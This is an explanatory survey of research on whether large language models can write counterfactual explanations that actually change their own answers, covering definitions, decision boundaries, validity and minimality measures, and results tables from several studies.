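# Counterfactual explanations by large language models: self-explanations, executable counterfactuals and flip rates

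## Counterfactual explanations and decision boundaries

A counterfactual explanation of a decision describes a changed input that would have led to a different decision. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) give a medical example in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*. A clinician tells a large language model about a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 135 mmHg, and the model rates his risk of heart disease as high. The clinician asks what would have to be different for the model to answer "low risk", and the model replies that it would have given that answer if his systolic blood pressure had been 110 mmHg.

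This reply is not medical advice but a claim that the model will output "low risk" if given the same man with 110 in place of 135. The claim can be true even if the model's medical judgement is very poor, and anyone with access to the model can check it by entering the new figure. When the model that made the decision also writes the explanation, as here, researchers call the result a self-generated counterfactual explanation, or SCE. Earlier methods instead used an external tool, such as an algorithm that swaps keywords until the label changes or a second language model that proposes edits.

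### How a language model classifies

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A user can turn it into a classifier by describing a case in words and offering a fixed set of answers. Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, did this with rows of US census survey data. Their prompt names the population (US residents surveyed in 2018), lists one person's features in short sentences, and asks whether the person's income was (A) below $50,000 or (B) above it. The next token should be A or B.

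Before producing that token, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A logit can be any number, so the softmax function converts logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing each result by their total. Suppose "high" has a logit of 4 and "low" has a logit of 3. If we ignore all other tokens, "high" has a probability of 73% and "low" 27%. In *Probing the Decision Boundaries of In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Zhao, Nguyen and Grover (2024) take the answer with the highest logit as the model's label. With two possible answers, this is equivalent to the probability threshold of 0.5 that Cruz and colleagues use. For closed models such as GPT-4o, Zhao and colleagues use the generated token as the label.

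Models normally choose each token at random according to its probability, so the generated token can differ from the most likely one. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. The software divides the logits by the temperature before applying the softmax. At a temperature of 1, the model in the example would answer "low" in about one run out of four, and at 0.5 in about one out of eight. At 0 it should always give the top answer, but the AI company Thinking Machines points out in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* that commercial services can still return varying outputs. Treating an input as having a single label is therefore a slight idealisation, and a poor one when two answers are nearly tied.

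Some companies now offer language models made only for such decisions, including TypeSafe's Jev and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna Decisions. *Typed Decision Models on Tabular Data* (2026) compares these two with ordinary language models. Nearly all research on SCEs uses general-purpose models with a prompt like the one above.

### The decision boundary

If we give the model every blood pressure from 90 to 180 while holding the patient's age, sex and cholesterol fixed, it might output "low risk" up to 128 and "high risk" from 129 on. The decision boundary, which separates inputs with different labels, would then lie between 128 and 129, and the patient's reading of 135 would be 7 mmHg from the nearest reading that changes the output. The output could also switch more than once. If it were "low risk" at 120, "high risk" at 121 and "low risk" again at 122, the boundary would consist of several points.

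With two features, the inputs form a plane and the decision boundary is a line or curve across it. In one task, Mayne and colleagues asked models to predict income from age and education alone. With 80 ages and 24 levels of education, there are only 1,920 possible combinations, so the researchers could ask a model about every one and map its decision boundary completely.

Zhao and colleagues drew similar maps for a more abstract task. They put labelled points with two numerical features into the prompt and asked the model to classify each point of a 50 by 50 grid, at 2,500 queries per map. Even where a straight line separated the two classes, the Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and GPT-4o models, which date from 2023 and 2024, all produced fragmented regions in which a small change in a feature could switch the label. Shuffling the examples in the prompt moved the boundary of Llama 3 8B. More recently,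 *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (2026) mapped Claude Opus 4.6's predictions on a 20 by 20 grid after 60 labelled examples, taking a majority vote over ten shuffled orders of the queries, and compared them with the boundary implied by the model's own explanation. Fragmentation makes explanation harder because the nearest input with another label may be in a small region that no simple rule about the features would predict.

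Free text has no such axes. *A Survey on Natural Language Counterfactual Generation* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which adding one word turns the negative review "The film was boring" into the positive "The film was barely boring". Replacing "boring" with "tedious" also changes one word but leaves the sentiment negative. Counting edits puts the two rewrites about equally far from the original, although a reader would consider the second much closer.

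Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, therefore use more than one measure of the distance between texts. One is edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into the other, divided by the length of the longer text. Another compares embeddings, lists of numbers that a separate model computes to represent each text's meaning. Neither measure lets researchers map the whole decision boundary, because nobody can list every possible review. The problem is harder when the output is also free text. *Decision Potential Surface* (2025) treats each generated token as a choice among the whole vocabulary, derives a formal boundary for entire responses, and concludes that computing it directly is intractable. Experiments on SCEs mostly avoid this added difficulty by asking for a short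 label.

### The nearest input with a different answer

Write f(x) for the label that the model gives to input x, and d(x, z) for the distance between x and another input z. The counterfactual for x, in the definition that Kalyvas and colleagues use, is the input x′ that solves

x′ = argmin d(x, z) over all inputs z such that f(z) ≠ f(x).

The counterfactual for an input is the nearest input to which the model gives a different label. When there are more than two labels, the person asking usually chooses a target label, y′, and the condition becomes f(z) = y′. If only blood pressure may vary, the patient's counterfactual is a blood pressure of 128, at a distance of 7 from the original input.

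The definition came into machine learning largely through Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell's *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), a paper about what people can ask for when an automated system makes a decision about them. In its example, an applicant with an income of £30,000 is refused a loan but would have been approved with an income of £45,000. The paper's method finds such counterfactuals by keeping a trained model fixed and using an optimiser to search for an input that produces the desired output while staying close to the original.

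Everything then depends on how the search measures closeness. As a sensible first choice Wachter and colleagues propose

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ,

where the sum runs over the features k, and MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, is the typical gap between a value of that feature and its median in the data. A change in a feature that varies widely among people thus costs less than an equal change in one that hardly varies.

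The choice of distance measure can determine which explanation is produced. Suppose that the median absolute deviation is 10 mmHg for blood pressure and 5 years for age, and that the model would also have answered "low risk" for a man of 57 with a reading of 135. Lowering the blood pressure by 7 mmHg is a distance of 0.7 and lowering the age by 3 years is a distance of 0.6, so the formal counterfactual is the younger man. Wachter and colleagues had a worse problem with data on law students. With an unscaled distance, their search proposed college grade averages of 8.4 and −1.6, because grades have a much shorter range than entrance exam scores and changing them added little to the distance. When they scaled each feature by its spread, the grades stayed within the normal range.

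The idea of a nearest alternative is older and comes from philosophy. Philosophers commonly attribute it to Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, who analysed sentences of the form "if A had been the case, C would have been", though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) notes that several others developed it at about the same time and quotes a still earlier statement of it from 1964. Lewis's own opening example, which Arregui (2025) discusses in *Counterfactuals*, is that kangaroos without tails would topple over. On his account the sentence concerns situations in which kangaroos lack tails and which otherwise resemble ours as much as that lack permits. Lewis (1973), in *Causation*, states the rule exactly: the conditional is true if some possible world with both A and C is closer to the actual world than any world with A and without C. (It is also true, trivially,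 if A is impossible.)

Lewis deliberately left "closer" vague, holding that ordinary judgements of similarity are vague too. He also allowed ties, and he didn't assume that a closest world always exists, since there might be an endless series of ever closer worlds. A search over inputs requires a numerical distance between every pair of inputs, so whoever defines d has to settle by convention what Lewis left to judgement. On a finite grid of patients, a nearest counterfactual exists whenever at least one patient receives the other label, though several may tie.

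Wachter and colleagues limited their counterfactuals to describing how a model's output depends on its input, so they require no knowledge of causes in the world. Computer scientists also use the word "counterfactual" when they ask what a program would have returned on a different input with its hidden values unchanged, which they answer by running the program.

### Why people want such explanations

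A person affected by a decision may want to understand it, contest it, or get a different result next time. Wachter and colleagues argue that a counterfactual can help with all three without explaining the model's internal workings. Those workings are hard to convey even in small systems. The network they trained on the law-school data had 941 weights, and a language model has billions. An applicant needs no technical knowledge to understand "At £45,000 you would have had the loan", and one whose income was recorded wrongly can see that the error mattered.

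The nearest counterfactual may not be the most useful one. A 60-year-old patient cannot become 57 again, although a clinician might want to know that being three years younger would have changed the model's prediction. Wachter and colleagues therefore recommend giving several different counterfactuals. If the nearest counterfactual changes an applicant's race, the decision depended on race. But they warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant.

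### Validity and minimality

A proposed counterfactual is valid if the model gives the intended label when it classifies the altered input from scratch. The validity of a set of explanations is the share that are valid. Minimality is how close the edit is to the smallest one that would have produced that label.

Validity is cheap for anyone willing to change everything. Replace the 60-year-old patient with a 25-year-old woman whose readings are all excellent, and the model will almost certainly answer "low risk". The clinician learns nothing about which feature of the original patient mattered or by how much. Small edits are just as cheap if they need not work. Deleting a comma from a hostile film review is about as small as an edit can be, but if the review still counts as negative, the edit explains nothing, and a model that offers it as a counterfactual has misdescribed itself. (Should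 the comma really flip the label, the explanation would be valid and minimal, and it would expose a fault in the classifier. Image classifiers have faults of this kind, where changes that people can barely see produce a different label.)

The model's answer of 110 could be too low or too high. If the boundary is just above 128, the answer is valid but overshoots by 18 mmHg, implying that the patient's reading would have to fall by 25 when a fall of 7 would be enough. If the model still answers "high risk" at every reading down to 105, then 110 is false.

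Measuring the overshoot requires knowing the nearest counterfactual. Mayne and colleagues find it by querying the model on every possible input. In free text, researchers generally have to rely on how close an edit is to the original, and Kalyvas and colleagues state that a close edit is not necessarily the smallest possible one.

Authors also differ over what counts as success. In *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025) count a counterfactual as valid only if the model gives it the requested label. In one of their examples, a model has to rewrite an arithmetic problem so that its own answer changes from 16 to 25. It answers 26 on the rewritten problem, so the counterfactual is invalid even though the answer changed. Kalyvas and colleagues count any change of label as success and call the share of counterfactuals that succeed the flip rate,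 a term that other studies use for other quantities. The two criteria are equivalent when there are only two labels.

### Predict, edit, predict again

When an algorithm searches for a counterfactual, it queries the model as it goes and can discard candidates that fail. A model that writes its own explanation in a single reply has no such check, so somebody has to test the result afterwards. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, introduced the procedure that later studies follow:

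1. The model labels the original input.
2. The model edits the input so that it would give a different label.
3. The model labels the edited input in a new session, with no trace of the first two steps.

In one illustration, Llama 2 70B reads a résumé and answers that the candidate is not a good fit for a senior software engineering job. Asked for an edit of at most five words that would make it answer yes, it replaces a bachelor's degree in biology with one in computer science. In a new session, the model is given only the edited résumé and the original question. It answers yes, so the explanation passes the test.

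The new session is essential. The old conversation already contains a request for a résumé that should get a yes, and the model may answer yes because of that request, regardless of the résumé's content. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues ran the last step with and without the earlier conversation and found that including it had a large effect on measured validity.

Madsen and colleagues point out that a model might pass the test without any knowledge of itself. If it imitates human judgement well enough both when it labels and when it edits, its labels and edits will agree. A failure is also hard to interpret, since another wording of the request might have produced a valid edit. They therefore varied their prompts, and they regard even one wording that yields false explanations as a serious problem, because ordinary users may not question them.

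## Whether a model's own counterfactuals change its answer

Madsen and colleagues tested five models from 2023: Llama 2 with 7B and 70B parameters, Falcon 7B and 40B, and Mistral 7B. The Llama 2 and Mistral models reliably changed their own answers only on IMDB film reviews, where they had to rewrite a positive review as negative or the reverse. They were less reliable on two sets of multiple-choice reading questions and on entailment, the task of deciding whether one text implies another. The Falcon models did badly on all four.

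Llama 2 70B's results changed little whether the prompt asked what "you" would answer, what a human would answer, or simply what the sentiment was. This fits the researchers' suspicion that a model can pass by imitating human judgement.

Madsen and colleagues scored only the inputs that a model had first labelled correctly. Otherwise, a model that misread a positive review as negative, and was then asked to make it negative, could pass by changing nothing. Later studies avoid this problem by asking for a label other than the one the model gave. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of the test to rank explanations before putting them into prompts.

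### Seven models on six tasks

In 2025, Dehghanighobadi and colleagues ran a broader test on small and medium models from three families (Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma 2) and on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which was trained to reason at length. The models ranged from 7B to 70B parameters, and all have open weights.

The six tasks were:

- yes-or-no decisions about a person, such as whether to grant a loan
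- the census question about incomes above $50,000
- financial tweets, which the model labels bearish, bullish or neutral
- single sentences from film reviews, positive or negative
- school maths problems from a collection called GSM8K, with a whole number as the answer
- pairs of sentences, where the second may follow from the first, contradict it or do neither

In the simpler of two prompting methods, the researchers asked the model for its answer and then, in the same conversation, told it to revise the input so that the answer would change to a given target. For classification tasks they picked the target at random from the labels the model had not chosen, and for maths they set it by adding a random number from 1 to 10 to the model's answer.

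The table gives validity in per cent for this method at temperature 0. The first figure in each cell is for when the model labels its edited input in a new session, and the second is for when the earlier conversation is still in its context.

| Model | Yes/no decisions | Census income | Financial tweets | Film reviews | Maths | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 / 9 | 6 / 19 | 65 / 35 | 42 / 32 | 4 / 17 | 61 / 45 |
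| Llama 3.3 70B | 90 / 77 | 67 / 99 | 88 / 71 | 94 / 86 | 13 / 61 | 87 / 69 |
| Mistral 7B | 86 / 73 | 68 / 99 | 82 / 94 | 84 / 82 | 6 / 52 | 58 / 86 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 84 / 90 | 53 / 99 | 82 / 100 | 98 / 99 | 0 / 86 | 84 / 98 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 37 / 50 | 0 / 0 | 86 / 97 | 98 / 100 | 2 / 21 | 91 / 91 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 84 / 67 | 100 / 100 | 75 / 92 | 99 / 99 | 6 / 85 | 23 / 29 |
| R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 84 / 66 | 34 / 50 | 77 / 96 | 92 / 54 | 3 / 54 | 72 / 95 |

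In a new session, six of the seven models had a validity of at least 84% on film reviews. On maths, Llama 3.3 70B had a validity of 13%, and every other model was below 10%. Validity varied most on the census task, where the three medium models and the reasoning model ranged from 34% to 100% and Llama 3.1 8B had 6%.

Film reviews are probably the easiest case because success hardly depends on how the particular model classifies them. The prompt was to revise the review so that "the sentiment" became negative or positive, with no mention of the model's own answer. Nearly any competent classifier will label a clearly hostile sentence negative, so a model that can write one can do the task. The census task has no such shared standard. A 45-year-old's job and schooling don't determine whether that person earns more than $50,000, so an edit works only if it moves the description past the point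 where this particular model switches its answer.

The amount of editing does not explain the differences in success rate on the census task. Gemma 2 27B succeeded every time, with edits that changed about 14% of the text on average. R1 Distill Qwen 32B's successful edits changed about 12%, but two-thirds of its attempts failed.

Some figures for Gemma 2 9B mean very little, because the model often failed to produce a usable rewrite. It produced one for 16% of the yes-or-no decisions, 19% of the maths problems and 0.2% of the roughly 500 census records, which amounts to a single record.

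A reader who sees only the rewritten text has little evidence of whether it will change the model's answer. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues found that length sometimes helps distinguish valid rewrites from invalid ones. For Mistral 7B, the average lengths of the two groups differed by 81% on film reviews but did not differ on financial tweets.

### An arithmetic example

In the arithmetic problem mentioned earlier, Ken puts jelly beans in a box until it weighs 2 pounds. He adds enough brownies to triple the weight, then another 2 pounds of jelly beans, then enough gummy worms to double the weight. The final weight is (2 × 3 + 2) × 2 = 16 pounds, and Llama 3.1 70B answers correctly.

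When asked to revise the problem so that its own answer would be 25, the model changes only the first weight, from 2 pounds to 3. The correct answer to the revised problem is (3 × 3 + 2) × 2 = 22, not 25. Given the revised problem as a new question, the model answers 26.

The model picked a sensible number to change and moved it in the right direction. A first weight of 3.5 pounds would have given exactly 25, but no whole number of pounds would have, because each added pound raises the correct answer by 6, from 16 to 22 to 28.

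The model made two separate errors here. It wrote a problem whose correct answer is not 25, and then it got that problem wrong. If it had miscalculated the answer to the revised problem as 25, the explanation would still have been valid. Conversely, a model could write 3.5 pounds, which is arithmetically correct, and fail the test by adding incorrectly afterwards.

The single-digit results on GSM8K reflect weak mental arithmetic and a narrow target as well as poor self-knowledge, and the experiment does not separate these causes. The prompt told models to give only the final integer, so a model that normally writes out its working could not do so in its answer, and might do much better if it could. The target was also one exact number, so an answer that was off by one failed, whereas a rewritten film review only had to switch to the one other label.

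### When the earlier conversation stays in view

The second figures in the table show how much difference the earlier conversation makes. Mistral Small 24B goes from 0% to 86% on maths, which moves it from last to first among the seven models. Gemma 2 27B goes from 6% to 85%.

Dehghanighobadi and colleagues conclude that information that should be irrelevant affects the models' mathematical reasoning. The simplest explanation is that the models copy the target from the request, but the researchers did not test this directly.

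Copying can't fully explain the results, however, because validity sometimes falls. Of the 42 combinations of model and task in the table, validity rises in 25, falls in 13 and stays the same in 4. R1 Distill Qwen 32B drops from 92% to 54% on film reviews. Both Llama models do worse on four of the six tasks, and Llama 3.1 8B drops from 33% to 9% on yes-or-no decisions. The earlier conversation also contains the model's original answer, which a model may be inclined to repeat. The requested answer and the original answer would then have opposing effects, and their relative strength would differ between models. This is a guess that the study doesn't test.

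Testing a counterfactual in the original conversation can therefore overstate or understate its validity. On the census task, such a test would give Mistral Small 24B a validity of 99%, but the model gives the intended answer only 53% of the time when it sees the record without the earlier conversation. A user who receives a counterfactual in a chat and then asks the model there to judge the changed version is running the same unreliable test.

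A counterfactual should be tested in a new session because the explanation is a claim about how the model would normally decide. If a bank uses a model to screen loan applications, an applicant who was told "with a higher income you would have been approved" will later submit a new application, and the model will process it with no record of the request for a counterfactual. If the model normally decides in the middle of a long conversation, a fair test should keep that conversation and remove only the explanation and the request for it.

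### Whether larger models do better

Dehghanighobadi and colleagues write that smaller models tend to produce valid counterfactuals more often than larger ones. Kalyvas and colleagues concluded the opposite in September 2026, calling model size the strongest determinant of explanation quality.

Kalyvas and colleagues tested ten models, four from the Llama 3 family and six from the Qwen 2.5 family, ranging from 1B to 72B parameters. The paper is recent, but the models date from 2024. They judged film reviews and decided whether a statement follows from a paragraph, choosing between two labels in each task. Each model always classified its edited text separately from the earlier steps.

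The researchers compared three ways of asking for the edit. The plain prompt gave the model the text's label and asked for a minimal change that would make "the classifier" predict the other one. The second version put the original classification and the edit request in one conversation. The third asked the model to list the words responsible for the label before changing any. The table gives the flip rates, in per cent, for the plain prompt and the third version.

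| Model | Reviews, plain | Reviews, words first | Entailment, plain | Entailment, words first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3.0 | 3.5 | 22.4 | 10.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 43.7 | 46.2 | 20.7 | 24.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.9 | 93.5 | 64.8 | 64.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 82.4 | 89.4 | 87.2 | 87.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 16.6 | 11.6 | 52.8 | 55.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 21.6 | 28.6 | 55.4 | 71.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 64.8 | 80.9 | 80.0 | 85.4 |
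| Qwen 2.5 14B | 80.9 | 73.9 | 84.4 | 83.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 92.0 | 82.4 | 94.7 | 90.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 94.0 | 82.9 | 93.7 | 92.0 |

Across all models, tasks and prompts, the rank correlation between model size and flip rate is 0.87, where 1 would mean that a larger model always has a higher flip rate. In a regression that controls for task, model family and prompt, each doubling in size is associated with a flip rate 11.9 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 9.2 to 14.7). Kalyvas and colleagues treat these figures as descriptive because they calculated them from averages that share the same texts and model families.

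The slope is an average over a curve that flattens. With the plain prompt on film reviews, Llama's flip rate rises 77 points over the three doublings from 1B to 8B, but only 2.5 points over the next three, from 8B to 70B. On entailment, it still rises 22 points from 8B to 70B. The line is unsuitable for predicting the flip rates of larger models because it would soon exceed 100%.

The smallest Llama's 3% flip rate also has more than one possible cause. The model may write poor edits, or it may give almost every review the same label, in which case even an excellent edit would not change the label.

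The disagreement with the 2025 study mostly disappears in that study's own figures. Its three families each have a small and a medium model, which makes 18 comparisons over six tasks. In the earlier table of results, validity in a new session is higher for the larger model in 12 comparisons and for the smaller model in 5, with one tie. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues say the sentence pairs are an exception to their rule, with Gemma 2 27B beating Gemma 2 9B, but their table shows 91% for the smaller model and 23% for the larger.

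They also repeated the experiment at a temperature of 0.5 and with a second prompting method, which gives 72 comparisons in all. The larger model wins 49. But the families differ greatly:

| Family | Larger model has higher validity |
|---|---|
| Llama (8B and 70B) | 24 of 24 |
| Gemma 2 (9B and 27B) | 19 of 24 |
| Mistral (7B and 24B) | 6 of 24 |

The Gemma count somewhat overstates the larger model's advantage, because on three of the six tasks it relies on the few usable rewrites from the 9B model. Without those three tasks, the larger model wins 9 of the 15 remaining comparisons in the main table. The Mistral result is the opposite and fits the statement about smaller models well. However, models within a family differ in more than size. Mistral 7B v0.3 and Mistral Small are separate releases, and the study pairs Llama 3.1 8B with the later Llama 3.3 70B.

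The two studies' results agree on the tasks they roughly share. Kalyvas and colleagues' models of 70B or more have higher flip rates than the 7B or 8B model of the same family in 10 of 12 comparisons. In the 2025 study, the larger model scores higher in 5 of 6 comparisons on film reviews and sentence pairs. The exception is Gemma 2 27B, which scores 23% on sentence pairs. This may be a fluke, since the same model has a validity of 73% at a temperature of 0.5.

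It seems that very small models are bad at writing counterfactuals that change their own answers, and that larger models are usually better on common language tasks. Above about 7B parameters, the model family and the task can matter more than size. The claim that smaller models generally do better has little support in the figures behind it.

### Asking for reasons first

Both groups tried to improve the edits by making the model identify its reasons first. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues asked for the words, phrases or sentences that led to the original answer, then told the model to change only those, and as little as possible. This usually reduced validity, although they describe the effect as mixed. At a temperature of 0, validity in a new session fell in 30 of the 42 combinations of model and task, rose in 11 and stayed at zero in one. On yes-or-no decisions it fell for all seven models,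 including from 90% to 47% for Llama 3.3 70B.

Their most striking example of an improvement is doubtful. They report that Mistral Small 24B rises from 0% to 72% on maths, but their table gives 74% in a new session and 1% with the conversation in view. Every other model in that part of the table has higher validity with the conversation in view, as does Mistral Small itself at a temperature of 0.5 (67%, against 1% in a new session). The 74% and 1% may be swapped in the table.

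Kalyvas and colleagues also measured what share of a model's changes fell inside the passages that human annotators had marked as supporting each text's label. Asking for the responsible words first produced the highest share in 15 of 20 combinations of model and task. It also kept the edits closest to the original wording in 15 of 20.

When the model was asked for the words first, its edits changed its answer less often than edits made in the same conversation as the original classification, averaging a flip rate of 62.9% against 65.4%. Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that this kind of prompting lowers faithfulness, but the comparison with the plain prompt is less clear. The plain prompt averages 61.8% and has the lower flip rate in 11 of the 20 combinations. Asking for the words first consistently lowers the flip rate only in the larger Qwen models (14B, 32B and 72B), where it does so on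 both tasks. On film reviews, the 32B model drops from 92.0% to 82.4%.

One possible reason is that the instructions allow the model to change only words on its own list. If the list leaves out something that affects the classification, the model isn't allowed to change it, whereas the plain prompt lets it edit anything. Kalyvas and colleagues suspect that the edits reflect the structure the prompt imposes more than what drives the decision.

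Agreement with human annotators is weak evidence that an explanation is true, because the annotators marked what would persuade a person that a review is negative, and a model may have used something else. In that case, an edit to the obvious words will look right but leave the answer unchanged. The measure only compares locations in the text, and nobody in this study asked people how convincing they found the edits. Larger models did concentrate their changes more on the marked passages. For Qwen on film reviews, the share of changes inside those passages rose from 30% at 1.5B parameters to 59% at 72B.

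### Tests on newer models

No published study seems to give validity rates for the strongest models of late 2026. The closest is *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026), which tests how well models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, can answer questions about their own behaviour. In one of its nine tasks, a model writes an edit that would flip its own answer, and the researchers then run the edit to see if it does.

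The overall score, averaged over all nine tasks, measures improvement over a simple rule based on how the model usually behaves, regardless of the particular example. A score of 0 means no improvement and 1 is the maximum. The best of 18 models, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 0.147. General ability did not determine the ranking on individual tasks, and on one prediction task several smaller models beat stronger ones. The low scores give some reason to doubt that newer models have solved the problem, but they don't show how often the models' counterfactuals are valid, because most of the tasks ask for predictions instead of edits.

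*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) presents more favourable evidence from newer models such as GPT-5.2, whose explanations helped other models predict their answers to altered questions. This test differs because the explaining model does not have to find an alteration that changes its own answer.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi, 2026) tested edits that models wrote themselves, using 150 questions from US medical licensing exams. Two of the six models, GLM-4.7 Flash and MiniMax M2.5, are from early 2026, though neither is among the strongest of the year. After a model answered a question, the researchers picked another of the listed options as the target and asked the model for the smallest realistic change to the case that would make the target correct.

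MedGemma 27B, a model specialised in medicine, had to edit a case so that the loading dose of a drug for a 50 kg man would be 3,000 units instead of 60 × 50 × 0.5 = 1,500. It doubled the patient's weight, and its answer changed as intended. GPT-4o mini had a harder case, in which it had to edit the description of a young man with signs of an inflammatory bowel disease so that a different tissue finding would be the most specific one for his condition. It changed the patient's sex to female, but its answer stayed the same.

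Only 228 of the 900 attempts, or 25.3%, were valid. The results for each model were:

| Model | Accuracy on the original questions | Valid edits |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 27B | 87.1% | 63.3% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 82.9% | 25.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 79.4% | 24.7% |
| OpenBioLLM 8B | 55.0% | 18.0% |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 71.9% | 10.7% |
| R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 81.6% | 10.0% |

R1 Distill Qwen 32B, the reasoning model from the 2025 study, reached 92% on film reviews there but 10% here, despite good accuracy on the exam questions. This is another sign that results depend heavily on the task.

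These percentages are not directly comparable with the earlier ones, because Deb Purkayastha and colleagues required an edit to be plausible and limited in scope as well as to produce the target answer. GPT-4o mini made most of the plausibility judgements, and no clinician checked them. The researchers chose the first option that differed from the model's answer as the target, whether or not a small change to the case could lead to it. The models also answered at a temperature of 0.7, so chance may have decided some close cases.

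Of the 672 failures, 385 left the answer unchanged. Another 175 changed it but altered more of the case than necessary. Counting those 175 as valid would raise the overall rate to about 45%.

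## Whether the edits are as small as they could be

An edit that changes a model's answer may still be much larger than necessary, but in free text researchers can rarely tell by how much. Suppose a model changes its own verdict on a 20-word review by replacing three words. To show that no smaller replacement would change the verdict, researchers would have to test every way of replacing one or two words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about a million one-word replacements and about 475 billion two-word replacements, not counting insertions and deletions.

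Mayne and colleagues avoided this problem by using tasks like the income one, where they could list every possible input. Each of their three tasks has two to four features, each with a short list of permitted values, and every combination of values is a case.

| Task | Features and permitted values | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Does this person earn more than $50,000? | age 17 to 96; 24 levels of education, from no schooling to a doctorate | 1,920 |
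| Does this house cost more than $1,500,000? | 500 to 10,000 sq ft in steps of 500; 1 to 5 bedrooms; 1 to 4 bathrooms; 1 to 4 floors | 1,600 |
| Does this patient have heart disease? | age 30 to 80 in steps of 5; sex; systolic blood pressure 110 to 180 in steps of 10; cholesterol 150 to 300 in steps of 15 | 1,936 |

A template turns each combination into a few short English sentences for the model to read, and the researchers work with the underlying numbers. Once a model had classified every case, they could look up the nearest case with the other label.

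Next, they asked the model to revise each case so that it would give the other answer. They already had the model's answer to the revised case from a conversation that didn't ask for a counterfactual, so they didn't have to submit it again.

### Gower's distance and excess distance

To decide which case is nearest, Mayne and colleagues use Gower's distance, named after the author of a 1971 paper. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists it among the measures already in use for counterfactuals. It divides the change in each feature by that feature's full range and averages the results:

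d(x, x′) = (1/p) Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / (maxₖ − minₖ),

where p is the number of features and the sum runs over the features k. Education counts by its rank among the 24 levels, and a change of sex counts as 1. The distance is 0 for identical cases and 1 for cases at opposite extremes on every feature.

The excess distance of a proposed counterfactual x′ is

d(x, x′) − d(x, x*),

where x* is the nearest case to which the model gives the other label. Mayne and colleagues average it over valid proposals only. They also report exact matches, the share of all cases for which the model proposes a nearest counterfactual.

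Suppose a model predicts that a house with 3 bedrooms, 2 bathrooms, 2 floors and 3,000 sq ft is worth less than $1,500,000. When asked what changes to the house would have made it answer "above", it proposes raising every feature to its maximum.

| Feature | Original | Proposal | Change divided by range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedrooms | 3 | 5 | 2 / 4 = 0.500 |
| Bathrooms | 2 | 4 | 2 / 3 = 0.667 |
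| Floors | 2 | 4 | 2 / 3 = 0.667 |
| Area (sq ft) | 3,000 | 10,000 | 7,000 / 9,500 = 0.737 |

The average of the last column is 0.643. If the nearest house the model puts above $1,500,000 is the same house with 4,500 sq ft, its distance is (1,500 / 9,500) / 4 = 0.039. The proposal's excess distance is then 0.643 − 0.039, or about 60% of the greatest distance possible on the grid.

Gower's distance, like any distance, has value judgements built in. Adding one bedroom (0.063) counts as a larger change than adding 2,000 square feet (0.053), and changing a patient's sex counts as much as raising their blood pressure from 110 to 180. The measure also does not separately measure the number of features changed, which *Unifying VXAI* treats as a second aspect of minimality. Mayne and colleagues preferred it to more complex measures because a language model can calculate it within its reply.

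### Two ways of asking

The seven models date from 2024 and early 2025: Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, two DeepSeek-R1 models trained to reason at length (32B and 70B), Claude Sonnet 3.7 without its extended reasoning, GPT-4.1 and o3. All ran at temperature 0 except o3, which has a fixed temperature of 1.

Each model received two kinds of request in separate conversations. The unconstrained request asked for a revision that would change the model's answer and listed the permitted values of each feature, without mentioning the size of the change. The minimal request asked for the smallest revision that would change the answer, explained Gower's distance, and specified that the revised case should fall "just the other side of your internal decision boundary".

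Each cell in the table shows validity in per cent, followed by the mean excess distance of the valid proposals.

| Model | Income, unconstrained | Income, minimal | Houses, unconstrained | Houses, minimal | Heart disease, unconstrained | Heart disease, minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 99.5 / 0.15 | 50.0 / 0.02 | 100 / 0.32 | 14.8 / 0.01 | 100 / 0.19 | 31.6 / 0.01 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 / 0.14 | 15.2 / 0.03 | 100 / 0.41 | 10.3 / 0.01 | 100 / 0.30 | 25.3 / 0.01 |
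| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 89.0 / 0.11 | 10.5 / 0.01 | 91.9 / 0.35 | 12.8 / 0.01 | 93.7 / 0.41 | 33.7 / 0.02 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 92.5 / 0.06 | 10.3 / 0.01 | 77.5 / 0.30 | 21.4 / 0.03 | 91.3 / 0.30 | 25.5 / 0.01 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 99.5 / 0.11 | 67.1 / 0.02 | 99.9 / 0.37 | 18.4 / 0.07 | 100 / 0.47 | 23.1 / 0.07 |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.5 / 0.15 | 51.5 / 0.03 | 100 / 0.38 | 19.3 / 0.05 | 100 / 0.34 | 19.2 / 0.01 |
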